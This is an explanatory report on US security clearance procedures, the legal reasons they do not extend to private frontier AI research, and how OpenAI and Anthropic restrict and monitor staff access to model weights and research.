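# Security clearances and the vetting of employees at private AI companies

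## What does a security clearance involve?

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level. Information is classified when a government formally marks it as needing protection because its disclosure would damage national security. The United States uses three levels: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. The government investigates a person's life before granting a clearance and continues to check on them afterwards. Clearances are one form of personnel vetting, which is any process for deciding whether to trust a person with access.

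Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments increasingly treat what these companies hold as a national security matter, but an engineer generally needs no clearance to build or train their models. Whether that is a gap, and what might fill it, depends on what a clearance does in practice. This section describes the American process because most of these companies are American.

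Suppose two engineers accept job offers. One joins a frontier AI company and will help train its next model. Like every American employer, the company must check the engineer's identity and right to work in the United States. It will probably also buy a background check, in which a screening firm confirms degrees and past jobs and searches for criminal records. The company alone judges the results, and the engineer signs a contract with a confidentiality clause.

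The other engineer joins a defense contractor to work on a Top Secret program. The contractor asks for much the same things. The government then asks where the engineer has lived, who the engineer's relatives are and what citizenship they hold, which foreigners the engineer knows well, and whether the engineer has any history of debt, drug use or arrest.

### From sponsorship to investigation

A contractor's engineer needs an employer with classified government work to sponsor the application. The engineer then fills in Standard Form 86 (SF-86), a questionnaire of more than a hundred pages. It covers ten years of addresses, jobs and schooling, and has sections on relatives, foreign contacts and travel, finances, drugs, police records and mental health. In *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, officials at most of the agencies questioned said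 the application takes 3 to 10 days to complete, plus another 2 to 5 if it needs correcting. Deliberately lying on the form is a crime and can by itself lead to denial.

The government is replacing the SF-86 and two other vetting questionnaires with a single Personnel Vetting Questionnaire that has simpler questions. It has used the same three forms for over 30 years, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that runs vetting reform. The rollout began in April 2026, but agencies collected only a little over 300 of the new forms between April and June, so a new applicant should still expect the SF-86.

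The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, carries out about 95% of federal background investigations, according to GAO. The depth of an investigation depends on its tier. The older system has five tiers, with Tier 3 used for Secret clearances and Tier 5 for Top Secret. A reform now being phased in reduces the five tiers to three: Low, Moderate (which includes Secret) and High (which includes Top Secret). In April 2026 the FBI became the first agency approved to investigate under the new standards, and the rest are due to follow by the end of fiscal year 2027.

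For both levels, investigators begin by running fingerprints through the FBI, pulling a credit report, searching other agencies' files and looking for criminal history. For a Secret clearance, they may do little else. If something in a Tier 3 case triggers an interview with the applicant, DCSA's (2025) price list for fiscal year 2027 adds a charge of $1,056. In a Top Secret case the interview is standard, and investigators also talk to people who know the applicant, such as colleagues, neighbors and former spouses. Some agencies add a polygraph.

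### The decision

An official called an adjudicator then weighs the file against thirteen criteria. They appear in ODNI's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), also known as SEAD 4, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that binds every agency making these decisions. The criteria are:

- allegiance to the United States
- foreign influence
- foreign preference
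- sexual behavior
- personal conduct
- financial considerations
- alcohol consumption
- drug involvement and substance misuse
- psychological conditions
- criminal conduct
- handling of protected information
- outside activities
- use of information technology

Few of these lead to automatic rejection. Each guideline describes a concern, the facts that could raise it and the facts that could resolve it. Suppose the engineer has a brother living abroad. Under the foreign influence guideline, the contact counts against the engineer if it creates a heightened risk of pressure or inducement, and the adjudicator considers which country is involved and whether it targets Americans to obtain secrets. The adjudicator can count in the engineer's favor that the two are not close, or that the engineer has deep and longstanding ties to the United States and would likely resolve any conflict in its favor.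 ODNI calls this weighing of the good and bad in a person's whole life the whole-person concept. It includes how recent and frequent the conduct was, how old the person was at the time and whether the conduct is likely to happen again.

An adjudicator may grant eligibility only if doing so is clearly consistent with the interests of the United States, and ODNI's rule is that "any doubt shall be resolved in favor of the national security." Unresolved doubt therefore counts against the applicant, whereas in a criminal trial it favors the defendant. Under the guidelines, an adjudicator may not draw a negative inference solely from the fact that someone has had mental health counseling, or take adverse action solely on an examiner's technical reading of a polygraph. An adjudicator can also recommend approval with a warning, or with an exception where specific measures would manage the risk.

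### Eligibility and access

A favorable decision makes the engineer eligible for access, but the executive order on classified information adds two conditions. The engineer must sign a nondisclosure agreement, Standard Form 312, which sets out the duty to protect classified information and the criminal laws that apply to disclosing it. The engineer must also have a need to know, which means that someone who controls the information has determined that the engineer requires it for an authorized government purpose. For example, a Top Secret clearance for a submarine program does not entitle the engineer to read classified information about satellites.

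ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) reports that 4,243,937 people were eligible for access to classified information on October 1, 2019, but only 2,949,756 of them had access. Many of the others, such as people supporting the military, held eligibility in case they needed access at short notice.

A clearance is easy to confuse with an ordinary background check or a suitability decision. A background check gathers facts for an employer, who may use them in any lawful way. A suitability decision is about whether a person's character and conduct make them fit for federal employment. The Office of Personnel Management sets the policy for these decisions, which apply even to jobs that involve no classified material. The government also vets people for "sensitive positions", where the holder could do material harm to national security whether or not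 they see classified information. ODNI's definition covers only positions within a federal agency or in support of one, though a test based on potential harm might seem to fit an AI laboratory too.

### After the clearance

The government used to reinvestigate clearance holders about every five years, but it has now almost entirely stopped. DCSA retired its periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, the Performance Accountability Council reported, and with few exceptions it now enrolls people in continuous vetting instead. Automated checks search criminal, financial and other records and raise an alert when they find something new, such as an arrest, which a person then has to look into.

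Records miss much of what matters, so people with clearances must also report on themselves. ODNI's *Reporting Requirements for Personnel with Access to Classified Information* (2017), known as SEAD 3, sets out these duties, which increase with the level of access.

| Who must report | What they must report |
|---|---|
| Everyone with a clearance | Private foreign travel, normally with approval beforehand; contact with a foreign intelligence service; continuing close or intimate relationships with foreign nationals |
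| Holders of Secret access, in addition | Applying for foreign citizenship; using a foreign passport; arrests; bankruptcy or a debt more than 120 days overdue; attempts at blackmail or elicitation; alcohol or drug treatment |
| Holders of Top Secret access, in addition to nearly all of the above | Foreign bank accounts, property and business; voting in a foreign election; sudden gains of $10,000 or more; a foreign roommate for over 30 days; a live-in partner; marriage |

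Cleared employees must also alert the agency if a cleared colleague shows unexplained wealth, abuses alcohol, misuses government computer systems or refuses to follow security rules. These reporting requirements are demanding for private staff and burdensome to administer. DCSA's *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting* acknowledges the challenge of handling travel reports from more than a million cleared employees at 12,000 contractor facilities.

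People can lose a clearance for failing to report, or for anything that would have counted against them in the initial vetting. An agency may suspend their eligibility while it investigates. They get a written explanation, a chance to reply and an appeal, and the Pentagon has run a separate review program for contractors' staff under the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992). The agency makes the final decision, and the adjudicative guidelines create no right to have a court review it. An engineer whose job consists of classified work can lose the job without proof of wrongdoing.

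### How long it takes, what it costs and how many fail

The figure of about 150 days that applicants often hear for a Top Secret clearance leaves out the slowest tenth of cases and combines contractors with civil servants and very large numbers of military recruits, according to *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) from ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for cleared workers. An engineer at a contractor can expect a longer wait. ClearanceJobs also reported the averages for all contractor cases that DCSA presented to industry after the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended in June.

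| Initial clearance for contractor staff | Starting the case | Investigation | Decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 21 days | 59 days | 117 days | 197 days |
| Top Secret | 20 days | 97 days | 126 days | 243 days |

The decision now takes longer than the investigation at both levels. Comparisons with earlier years need care because a reporting error made the government look faster than it was from 2020 to 2024. GAO checked 42 timeliness statistics for one quarter of 2024 and found 36 inaccurate, mostly because DCSA had dropped the slowest cases separately in each phase instead of once for the whole process. Investigations have clearly sped up since then. On the old measure, which counts only the fastest 90% of cases, the Performance Accountability Council reports that the average investigation for high-risk cases, which include Top Secret, fell from 157 days in the summer of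 2025 to 67 in the spring of 2026. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), also from the council, gives the latest figure as 60, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact number.

Part of the hope for shorter waits rests on automation. By mid-2026, 39 agencies were using eVetting, a service that automates the decision in less complex cases and, the council says, gets people to work weeks sooner. In June 2026, a DCSA official said the agency is trying to have AI make "little tiny decisions" and then bring the result to a human, as reported in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Single steps may well have gone from months to hours, but the change has not yet shown up in the contractor averages, where a Top Secret case still takes eight months.

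Automated checks find an arrest or an overdue debt quickly, but they also create work for investigators, and assessing what a finding means is still slow. The number of pending DCSA investigations rose from a low of 98,000 in January 2026 to over 152,000 in the April–June quarter. New requests surged, and the number of cases in which an investigator had to follow up a continuous vetting alert tripled from 9,000 to 27,000. About 984,000 of the people enrolled in continuous vetting work for contractors, and ClearanceJobs described industry complaints that nobody can say how long an open alert will take to resolve.

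The council estimates that about 80% of workers undergoing federal vetting can start work on a preliminary decision, before their vetting is finished. However, only about half of agencies supplied data, and the figure includes jobs that involve no secrets.

The lower-level investigation is cheap. From October 1, 2026, DCSA charges government customers $455 for a Tier 3 investigation and $5,890 for a Tier 5, or $735 and $6,240 for Pentagon cases that include the clearance decision. Tier 5 costs more mostly because of labor. Ordered separately, an interview with someone who knows the applicant costs $424, while a credit check costs $12. Continuous vetting with adjudication adds $94.80 a year. At these rates, ten years of Top Secret vetting for one engineer would come to roughly $7,200, which is probably less than an employer loses if a well-paid engineer waits eight months to start work.

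Current totals are harder to find than prices. The 2019 count was 4.2 million eligible people, of whom about 1.4 million were eligible for Top Secret and roughly a million worked for contractors. More recently, Overbaugh (2026) told a House committee in a written statement that DCSA's vetting supports more than 4 million federal personnel, a figure that also includes people without clearances.

There is almost no public data on how often clearances are denied. The law requires an annual report to Congress on the share of intelligence agencies' reviews that end in denial or revocation, but the percentages are blacked out in the released copy of ODNI's report for 2019. Even a published rate would understate how many people the process filters out, because some withdraw partway through and others never apply.

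### What an AI company has to protect

The engineer at the AI company will work close to two valuable assets, model weights and algorithmic insights, but will see no classified documents. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Training can occupy thousands of specialized chips for months, but the result is a set of files. A trillion weights stored at one byte each fill about a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a phone. Whoever copies the files has the model without having paid to train it. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design knowledge behind the model, including knowledge of which approaches failed. They are found in code, in documents and in people's heads. A company can lock the weights away and log every attempt to copy them, but it cannot do that with what an engineer remembers, so protecting insights depends heavily on choosing whom to trust.

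### The separate functions of a clearance

Clearances bundle together several functions that do not have to come as a package. An employer or a legislature could adopt some of them and leave the rest:

- Screening, in which the government investigates and decides before the person sees anything secret.
- Continuing checks, which run for as long as the person stays enrolled.
- Duties to report one's own travel, relationships and finances, and the worrying conduct of colleagues.
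- Removal on suspicion, where doubt is enough to end access and nobody has to prove an offense.
- Criminal liability for disclosing the information, which the person acknowledges in writing before receiving any of it.

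## Why does the clearance system not cover private AI research?

The clearance system protects the government's own secrets, and a model that a private company trains is not one of them. The legal argument has four steps:

1. A clearance makes a person eligible to see classified information.
2. The government can classify information only if it owns the information, produced it or had it produced, or controls it.
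3. A model that a company trains for itself with its own money meets none of those conditions.
4. The company's engineers therefore handle nothing that a clearance would admit them to.

A separate rule stops a company from getting its staff cleared, even if it offers to pay. Both the argument and the rule have exceptions, so the gap comes partly from law and partly from choices that Congress, the president and the companies could change.

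### The government can classify only its own information

The second step comes from Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009. The order's text, as posted on the Obama White House's *21st Century Government* page, sets four conditions for classifying information. An official with written authority must make the decision. The information must be "owned by, produced by or for, or ... under the control of" the government. It must fall into one of eight categories. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause.

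The weights of a frontier model would probably meet every test for classification except ownership. One of the order's eight categories is scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and an official could easily describe the damage if a hostile state copied a model that is good at breaking into computer networks. But the order makes ownership part of its definition of "information", so it does not cover knowledge that belongs entirely to a company.

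Under the order, officials also may not classify basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security, and they must leave information unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it. In clearance decisions, by contrast, doubt about an applicant counts against granting the clearance.

A NASA regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Proprietary information*, covers companies that bring the agency a sensitive idea. If NASA declines to fund the proposal but believes it would merit classification "if it were under Government jurisdiction", the agency cannot classify the idea, but it should normally explain to the company why safeguarding would be appropriate.

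The word "control" is the least settled part of the test. The 1995 version of the order defined it as the power of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it, which would not cover a model that originated in a company. The 2009 order does not define the term. Nothing in that order suggests that regulating a product counts as control, though an administration might stretch the word to cover a heavily regulated model.

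### A company cannot order clearances for its staff

The National Industrial Security Program governs how private contractors get access to classified information. Its rules are in Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A company needs a clearance of its own, usually called a facility clearance, before any of its employees can see classified material.

According to the eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a company cannot apply for its own clearance. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it, and the company must need classified access for a legitimate government requirement. It must also have cleared people in its top management and security posts, and must not be under so much foreign ownership or influence that clearing it would be against the national interest.

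A company with a facility clearance still cannot request personnel clearances for all its engineers. Under the program's rules in the eCFR, an employee's access to classified information must be essential to work on a classified contract, and the company must request clearances for as few employees as possible. It may not build a "cache" of cleared employees. An AI company that won one small classified contract therefore could not use it to have the government investigate everyone with access to its model weights.

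The Department of Homeland Security can clear some people who have no classified contract. Under a rule on FindLaw, it may clear private partners in critical infrastructure so that it can share classified information about cyber threats with them. The eCFR defines critical infrastructure as systems, such as banks and power plants, that are so vital that losing them would debilitate security, the economy or public health. If an AI company qualified, its head of security could learn which foreign intelligence service was trying to steal its weights. However, the clearance would exist to protect the government's warning and would not give the government any say over who may handle the weights.

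### Nuclear information is the main exception

The law protects nuclear information based on its subject, regardless of who owns it. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* page cites the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which defines Restricted Data as all information concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (such as enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the information or removed it from the category. People often call such information "born secret".

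Private work can fall under this definition. Under the rule in FindLaw's *Can information generated by private entities*, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can decide that it does. They must make the decision in writing and cannot delegate it. The department must then announce the decision in the Federal Register, though the notice need not reveal any details.

The best-known example is SILEX, a laser method of enriching uranium that Australian scientists developed in 1992. In its *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001), the Department of Energy announced it was classifying parts of the technology as privately generated Restricted Data. Secrecy News (2001) reported that this was the first notice under a 1998 regulation, which the department had adopted after public interest groups criticized the idea of classifying private work. The technology's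 owners did not contest the decision.

Such cases are unusual. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process* called SILEX "the rarest of birds" in American classification policy. The Federation later reported in a correction that officials remembered other cases, including another laser enrichment technology and some laser fusion work at the company KMS Fusion in the early 1970s. The head of the department's classification office also said officials had long approached private researchers whose work might need review.

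A general-purpose AI model does not fit the definition of Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's rules in the eCFR require new Restricted Data to concern one of the listed nuclear subjects, and they presume that basic science, including mathematics and engineering, is unclassified. But if a model assembled a workable nuclear weapon design from public sources, the design could be Restricted Data even though nobody involved had a clearance. That would give the government a reason to control the design, but not to clear everyone who works on the model.

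Congress can protect information that the government does not own, but it has rarely tried. Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, a history of the system, identifies the Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954 as the only American statutes to establish a program for restricting information. A similar law for AI would be harder to write. In 1946 the government had built the entire American bomb program itself, and Congress could name a few fairly well-defined subjects to restrict. Today companies in several countries already know many of the methods for training a frontier model, and those methods overlap with the ones used for ordinary commercial software.

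### Secrecy orders apply to patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also applies to private work. The patent office lets defense agencies inspect applications that might affect national security. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the patent office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret, even if the government paid for none of the work. The agency must justify each order every year, and an inventor who willfully violates one can be imprisoned for up to two years. Roughly 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years.

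The power to impose secrecy orders on inventions does little to protect a frontier model because it depends on someone applying for a patent. A patent application has to explain an invention well enough for others to reproduce it, so AI companies have good reason to keep their most valuable methods as trade secrets. A secrecy order also restricts what the inventor may disclose but does not require the inventor's colleagues to undergo a background investigation.

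### Cleared engineers and their uncleared colleagues

Frontier AI companies do have some cleared staff. The Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025, and OpenAI said in early 2026 that cleared employees would be involved in its work on the Pentagon's classified networks.

When one of these companies copies its model onto a classified network, the questions officials ask there and the model's answers may be classified. An engineer who supports the system needs a clearance. A colleague at headquarters can work on the original weights without one, because using a copy does not make the government the owner of the model. If the company trained a special version on classified documents, the government could classify that version, but the original would remain unclassified.

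The two engineers could therefore have access to identical weights, though only the cleared one has to report foreign travel and undergo continuous vetting. These checks give the company some incidental protection, since they might reveal that the cleared engineer is in serious debt or in contact with a foreign intelligence service. They don't cover the other engineer, who may be able to do just as much damage.

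A company cannot easily use the clearance process to strengthen its own vetting. Under the industrial security rules in the eCFR, staff who review a colleague's SF-86 may use it only to check that the form is adequate and complete. They may not pass its contents to a manager who is deciding who gets access to model weights. The company's duty to report adverse information covers only employees with clearances. However, a contractor must tell the FBI about actual, probable or possible espionage at any of its locations, which seems to include an uncleared research office.

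### What the Constitution allows

Congress could change the ownership rule, but the First Amendment would limit its power to silence private researchers. The most direct test came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no clearance and had worked from public sources and interviews. The government argued that the article still contained Restricted Data, and a federal judge ordered the magazine not to publish it.

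The magazine appealed, but the government dropped the case that September after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. *The Progressive* then published the article. No appeals court ever upheld or reversed the trial judge's ruling. The ruling suggests that a court might block publication when a specific statute applies and the possible harm is nuclear war. It is weak support for restricting AI research in general, where the harm is usually harder to specify.

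Encryption is a closer comparison because, like AI, it consists of mathematics and code with both civilian and military uses. In the 1990s, the government controlled the export of strong encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it, and officials told him he needed a license. He sued, and in 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court later withdrew that decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

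Those rulings would help a researcher who wanted to publish a paper or source code about AI. They are much less certain to protect model weights. People write and read source code, but weights are billions of numbers that no programmer wrote and nobody can read as an explanation of anything. A court might decide that weights are mainly functional and allow the government to regulate what they do.

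In any case, vetting is a different kind of restriction. Morland and Bernstein wanted to publish, while an AI company that guards its weights wants to keep them secret. A rule about who may handle those weights would mostly affect employees' jobs, and the law on clearances is a partial guide to such rules. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), an engineer had lost his job at a defense contractor after the government revoked his clearance based on statements by people he could not question. The Supreme Court held that the Defense Department could not do this without explicit authorization from Congress or the president.

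Courts have since given the government wide discretion over clearances. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to one, and based much of its reasoning on the president's authority to control access to national security information. That reasoning is harder to apply to information that belongs to a company. If Congress required vetting at AI companies, it would probably need to give rejected employees a better chance to challenge the decision than clearance holders get.

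### What the law leaves open

| Measure | Possible under current law? | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| A company gets clearances for its staff to protect its own model | No | The president and agencies, by rewriting the clearance rules |
| The government classifies a private model that it neither owns nor controls | No, apart from nuclear information | Congress |
| The government pays a company to build a model for it and classifies the result | Yes | An agency with the money |
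| The government clears a company's security staff to receive threat warnings | Yes, if the company qualifies | Homeland Security, or an agency with a classified contract |
| The government requires vetting, without clearances, for people who can copy weights | Not without a new law, which Congress could probably pass | Congress |
| A company investigates its own staff more thoroughly | Yes, within the limits of employment law | The company |

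The law therefore rules out the most obvious solution, extending ordinary clearances to AI laboratories, but allows several others. Nuclear power plants already vet private employees without clearances, under federal rules that require checks. Nothing similar exists for AI, mostly for historical and economic reasons.

### Why nobody has closed the gap

Modern AI grew out of open academic research. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a paper that anyone could read and build on. Federal policy encouraged this openness. Under a 1985 directive from President Reagan, which universities still widely cite, the results of federally funded fundamental research were to remain unrestricted as far as possible. Vetting researchers would have made little sense when they presented their best ideas at public conferences. That explanation is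 weaker now that the leading American companies keep their most capable models' weights and many of their training methods secret.

A more current objection is that clearances are slow. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, an Institute for Law & AI report on bringing outside experts into government during an AI crisis, lists slow clearances among the main barriers. It also warns that the rules on drug use may disqualify or discourage some experts, especially in Silicon Valley. The report is about government service, but a company that required clearances would face the same problems. Companies could still vet new hires by starting them on less sensitive work while they wait, or by using a shorter process designed for the company's own risks.

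Competition makes it difficult for any company to introduce lengthy vetting alone. If one laboratory made every new engineer wait eight months, a rival could hire the same people within a week. The company would bear all the harm from the delay, while much of the benefit of preventing a theft would go to the country as a whole. A legal requirement for every American laboratory would remove the disadvantage at home, though foreign competitors could still hire faster.

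AI companies' dependence on foreign researchers is probably the hardest obstacle to remove. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a significant portion of the AI experts in America are not citizens, and that the clearances needed in a crisis are often open only to citizens. The industrial security rules in the eCFR allow a foreigner with rare and urgently needed skills limited access to classified information, but never to Top Secret information or Restricted Data. More money and investigators could shorten the wait for a clearance, but they would not make these researchers eligible for one. A separate vetting system for AI companies could admit noncitizens, but some of them have spent much of their lives in countries where American investigators may be unable to check records or interview anyone.

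## How do AI companies screen and monitor their own staff?

Frontier AI companies limit what employees can access on internal systems and watch for signs of theft. Much less is publicly known about how they vet those employees. Security clearance investigators ask about relatives, debts and foreign friends before an engineer sees anything secret. The measures that OpenAI and Anthropic describe, by contrast, mostly apply after an engineer starts work and are meant to make theft difficult for anyone.

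Nearly all the evidence on staff screening and monitoring comes from the companies themselves or from unnamed people talking to reporters, and most of it concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have also published safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists the security of model weights among the elements these policies share. But a company can promise to secure its weights without disclosing how it checks the people who handle them, and the practices of OpenAI and Anthropic don't show what the other three companies do.

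### Hiring

An engineer who joins an AI company probably goes through an ordinary background check, but the details are private. In a 2024 advertisement for an insider-risk manager, OpenAI promised to consider qualified applicants with arrest and conviction records, as a San Francisco ordinance requires. The promise implies that OpenAI may learn about a criminal record while hiring, but it doesn't show whether the company asks about debts or foreign contacts.

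Anthropic has published more about its security, though little of it concerns hiring. On its *Responsible Scaling Policy* page, Anthropic (2026) lists 17 groups of security measures that it planned in October 2024. They include "multiple clearance levels" for employees, which are the company's own access tiers, not government clearances. None of the 17 is a background check. Anthropic's *Risk Report: February 2026* describes ten notable controls on model weights, none of which concerns hiring.

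Anthropic may run background checks, since it holds a certificate under ISO 27001, an international security standard whose controls include screening job candidates. However, a company can be certified without a control if it justifies leaving it out, and the certificate does not show how thorough any screening is. Anthropic also reports several outside audits of its security but does not describe any of them as a test of how it vets staff.

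Anthropic requires everyone who uses Claude Gov, a version of its model for national security customers, to have at least a Secret clearance and work on an accredited network. The requirement does not apply to the engineers who trained the underlying commercial model.

### Access to model weights

Anthropic engineers who need access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person to approve the request at the time, according to a security report the company published in May 2025. The permission then expires automatically. *Frontier model security*, a 2023 Anthropic post, had recommended this approach to the whole industry and argued that nobody should have persistent access to critical systems.

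This is close to the need-to-know rule for classified information, except that the coworker can judge whether the request makes sense but has no file on the engineer's finances or foreign contacts. An engineer who has a valid work reason to open the weights but also a harmful private motive would probably get approval.

Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the environments where it keeps the weights. Because the files are so large, this gives the security team time to notice someone copying them. At 10 megabits per second, for example, copying a two-terabyte model would take more than 18 days. (Anthropic has not published its actual limits.) A speed limit does not protect algorithmic insights, which may fit in a single email.

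Anthropic does not claim that these controls would stop every employee. Its May 2025 report covers "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process weights, and excludes "sophisticated" insiders, meaning anyone who has persistent access to those systems or can request temporary access. Despite their names, the categories depend on access rather than skill, so the report excludes the engineers who would face the closest scrutiny under a clearance system.

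Until May 2025, Anthropic's policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", a narrower group than it excluded afterward. In its February 2026 risk report, the company explained that defending against sophisticated insiders requires security investments beyond what it has achieved so far. Sophisticated insiders were still out of scope six months later, according to a security blog's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The blog also reports Anthropic's view that no frontier developer can yet protect its weights against such insiders and the most capable state attackers. Second-person approval still applies to these engineers, but Anthropic gives no assurance that it would be enough.

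Both companies tightened access in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a company-wide effort begun in April reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. Before then, some accounts evidently still had the kind of persistent access that the company had advised against in 2023. Anthropic also redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described similar work to reduce standing privileges and improve security logs, prompted by worries about what its own models could do in a cyberattack.

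Some people who could reach an AI company's model weights work for other companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models on their cloud services. In a discussion of *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a critic argued that executives at those companies could have both the motive and the ability to abuse their position. Anthropic's side replied that this threat is outside the scope of its policy. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have insider threat protections but relies on them to vet their own employees.

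### Access to code and research

Insights are harder to secure than weights because researchers need to share them to do their work. The Washington Times (2024) reported in June on an investigation by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises federal agencies and had worked with the State Department. Gladstone spoke to insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other laboratories, and described weak security, including researchers who took their laptops to Starbucks to work. To protect its sources, Gladstone did not link problems to particular companies, so outsiders cannot tell which laboratories it was describing. Google DeepMind replied that it takes security seriously.

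A year later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had begun dividing its research into compartments, which the company called "information tenting". Only people formally "read in" to a project could discuss it, and OpenAI had used the system for its o1 model, according to City AM's account of the story, *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*. Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* drew on the same Financial Times story to describe fingerprint scanners at office doors and a rule that blocked outside internet connections unless someone approved them.

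Intelligence agencies use the phrase "read in" for admitting someone who already holds a clearance to a secret program. OpenAI reads people in based on whether they need the information, and the reports do not mention any deeper investigation of them. City AM reported that the compartments frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it was investing heavily in security and privacy to lead the industry, and denied that it was responding to a particular breach.

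More recent reporting suggests that much information remained outside the tents. In a November 2026 Reuters report carried by NDTV, five people familiar with OpenAI described years of internal warnings. Staff had raised concerns before ChatGPT launched in late 2022 and had taken them to senior leaders and the board. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

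Their main complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository. Anyone with access to it could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their job. The repository's size and complexity may once have offered some protection, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. The five people also said OpenAI had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. Three of them said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools.

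OpenAI disputes part of this. It told Reuters that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository holds only part of its code and no model weights or critical details of its models. It also said it had restricted access to sensitive work, which one of the five people confirmed, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. Both accounts could be true, since a company can protect its most valuable projects well and still let a new engineer read far more than the job requires.

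Other evidence in the Reuters report supports the complaint about wide access. In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI broke into ChatGPT accounts belonging to OpenAI employees. The firm said they then reached some internal systems, including the shared repository. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had reduced the risk of similar attacks. In 2023, another hacker took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said that person reached only Slack channels open to the whole company, which implies that every employee could have read the same material.

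Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, blamed competition, writing publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". His view carries some weight because he put his name to it, but he was describing the industry's incentives, not a specific failure at OpenAI. In August 2026, OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security, according to one of Reuters' sources.

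Anthropic has had trouble with Slack too. A startup called Cathedral Systems said in October 2026 that it had hacked into the company and reached channels where employees discussed sensitive model details. Anthropic described the breach more mildly, saying the data included some business contacts and basic account records. OpenAI then hired the same startup to help test its own defenses, according to a company post reproduced in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026). These tests can show whether an intruder could get in, but they don't check existing employees.

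### Monitoring at work

OpenAI's job advertisements give some idea of how it looks for insider threats. In the 2024 advertisement, OpenAI presented the job as part of a commitment to the White House and sought someone to combine data from different sources, develop warning signs and investigate suspicious activity with the legal and human resources departments. The manager would also oversee software that prevents data from leaving the company. In a January 2025 advertisement, *Insider Risk Investigator*, OpenAI sought experience with user behavior analytics, software that typically models how a person normally uses a system and flags anything unusual, such as an engineer downloading thousands of files from a project they have never worked on.

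A job advertisement shows what a company wants to build, but the team doing the work can later shrink. Zafar's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had dismissed members of its insider risk team, and OpenAI confirmed that it had made changes. The company has not abandoned the work, however. Its advertisement *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response*, still on a job board in March 2026, sought someone to write and adjust rules for detecting misuse of access and theft of intellectual property. OpenAI also said it had dedicated insider-risk programs, in a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*.

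Anthropic's 2024 plans included recording and reviewing access to model weights, planting fake weights that no honest employee would have a reason to open, and regularly sweeping its offices for surveillance equipment. In October 2026, OpenAI found a hidden recording device in an executive conference room and dismissed one of its engineers.

In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) says that by January 1, 2027, it wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI analyze them for worrying behavior by insiders, including its AI systems as well as its staff. It calls this an "eyes on everything" state. The goal suggests that the company's present records are incomplete or scattered.

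If Anthropic succeeds, its monitoring would be more intrusive at work than anything in continuous vetting, but the two methods detect different things. Continuous vetting could reveal that an engineer has stopped paying a mortgage, but it does not cover what the engineer does at a keyboard. Workplace monitoring could detect the same engineer copying files, though it would probably give no warning of the financial trouble.

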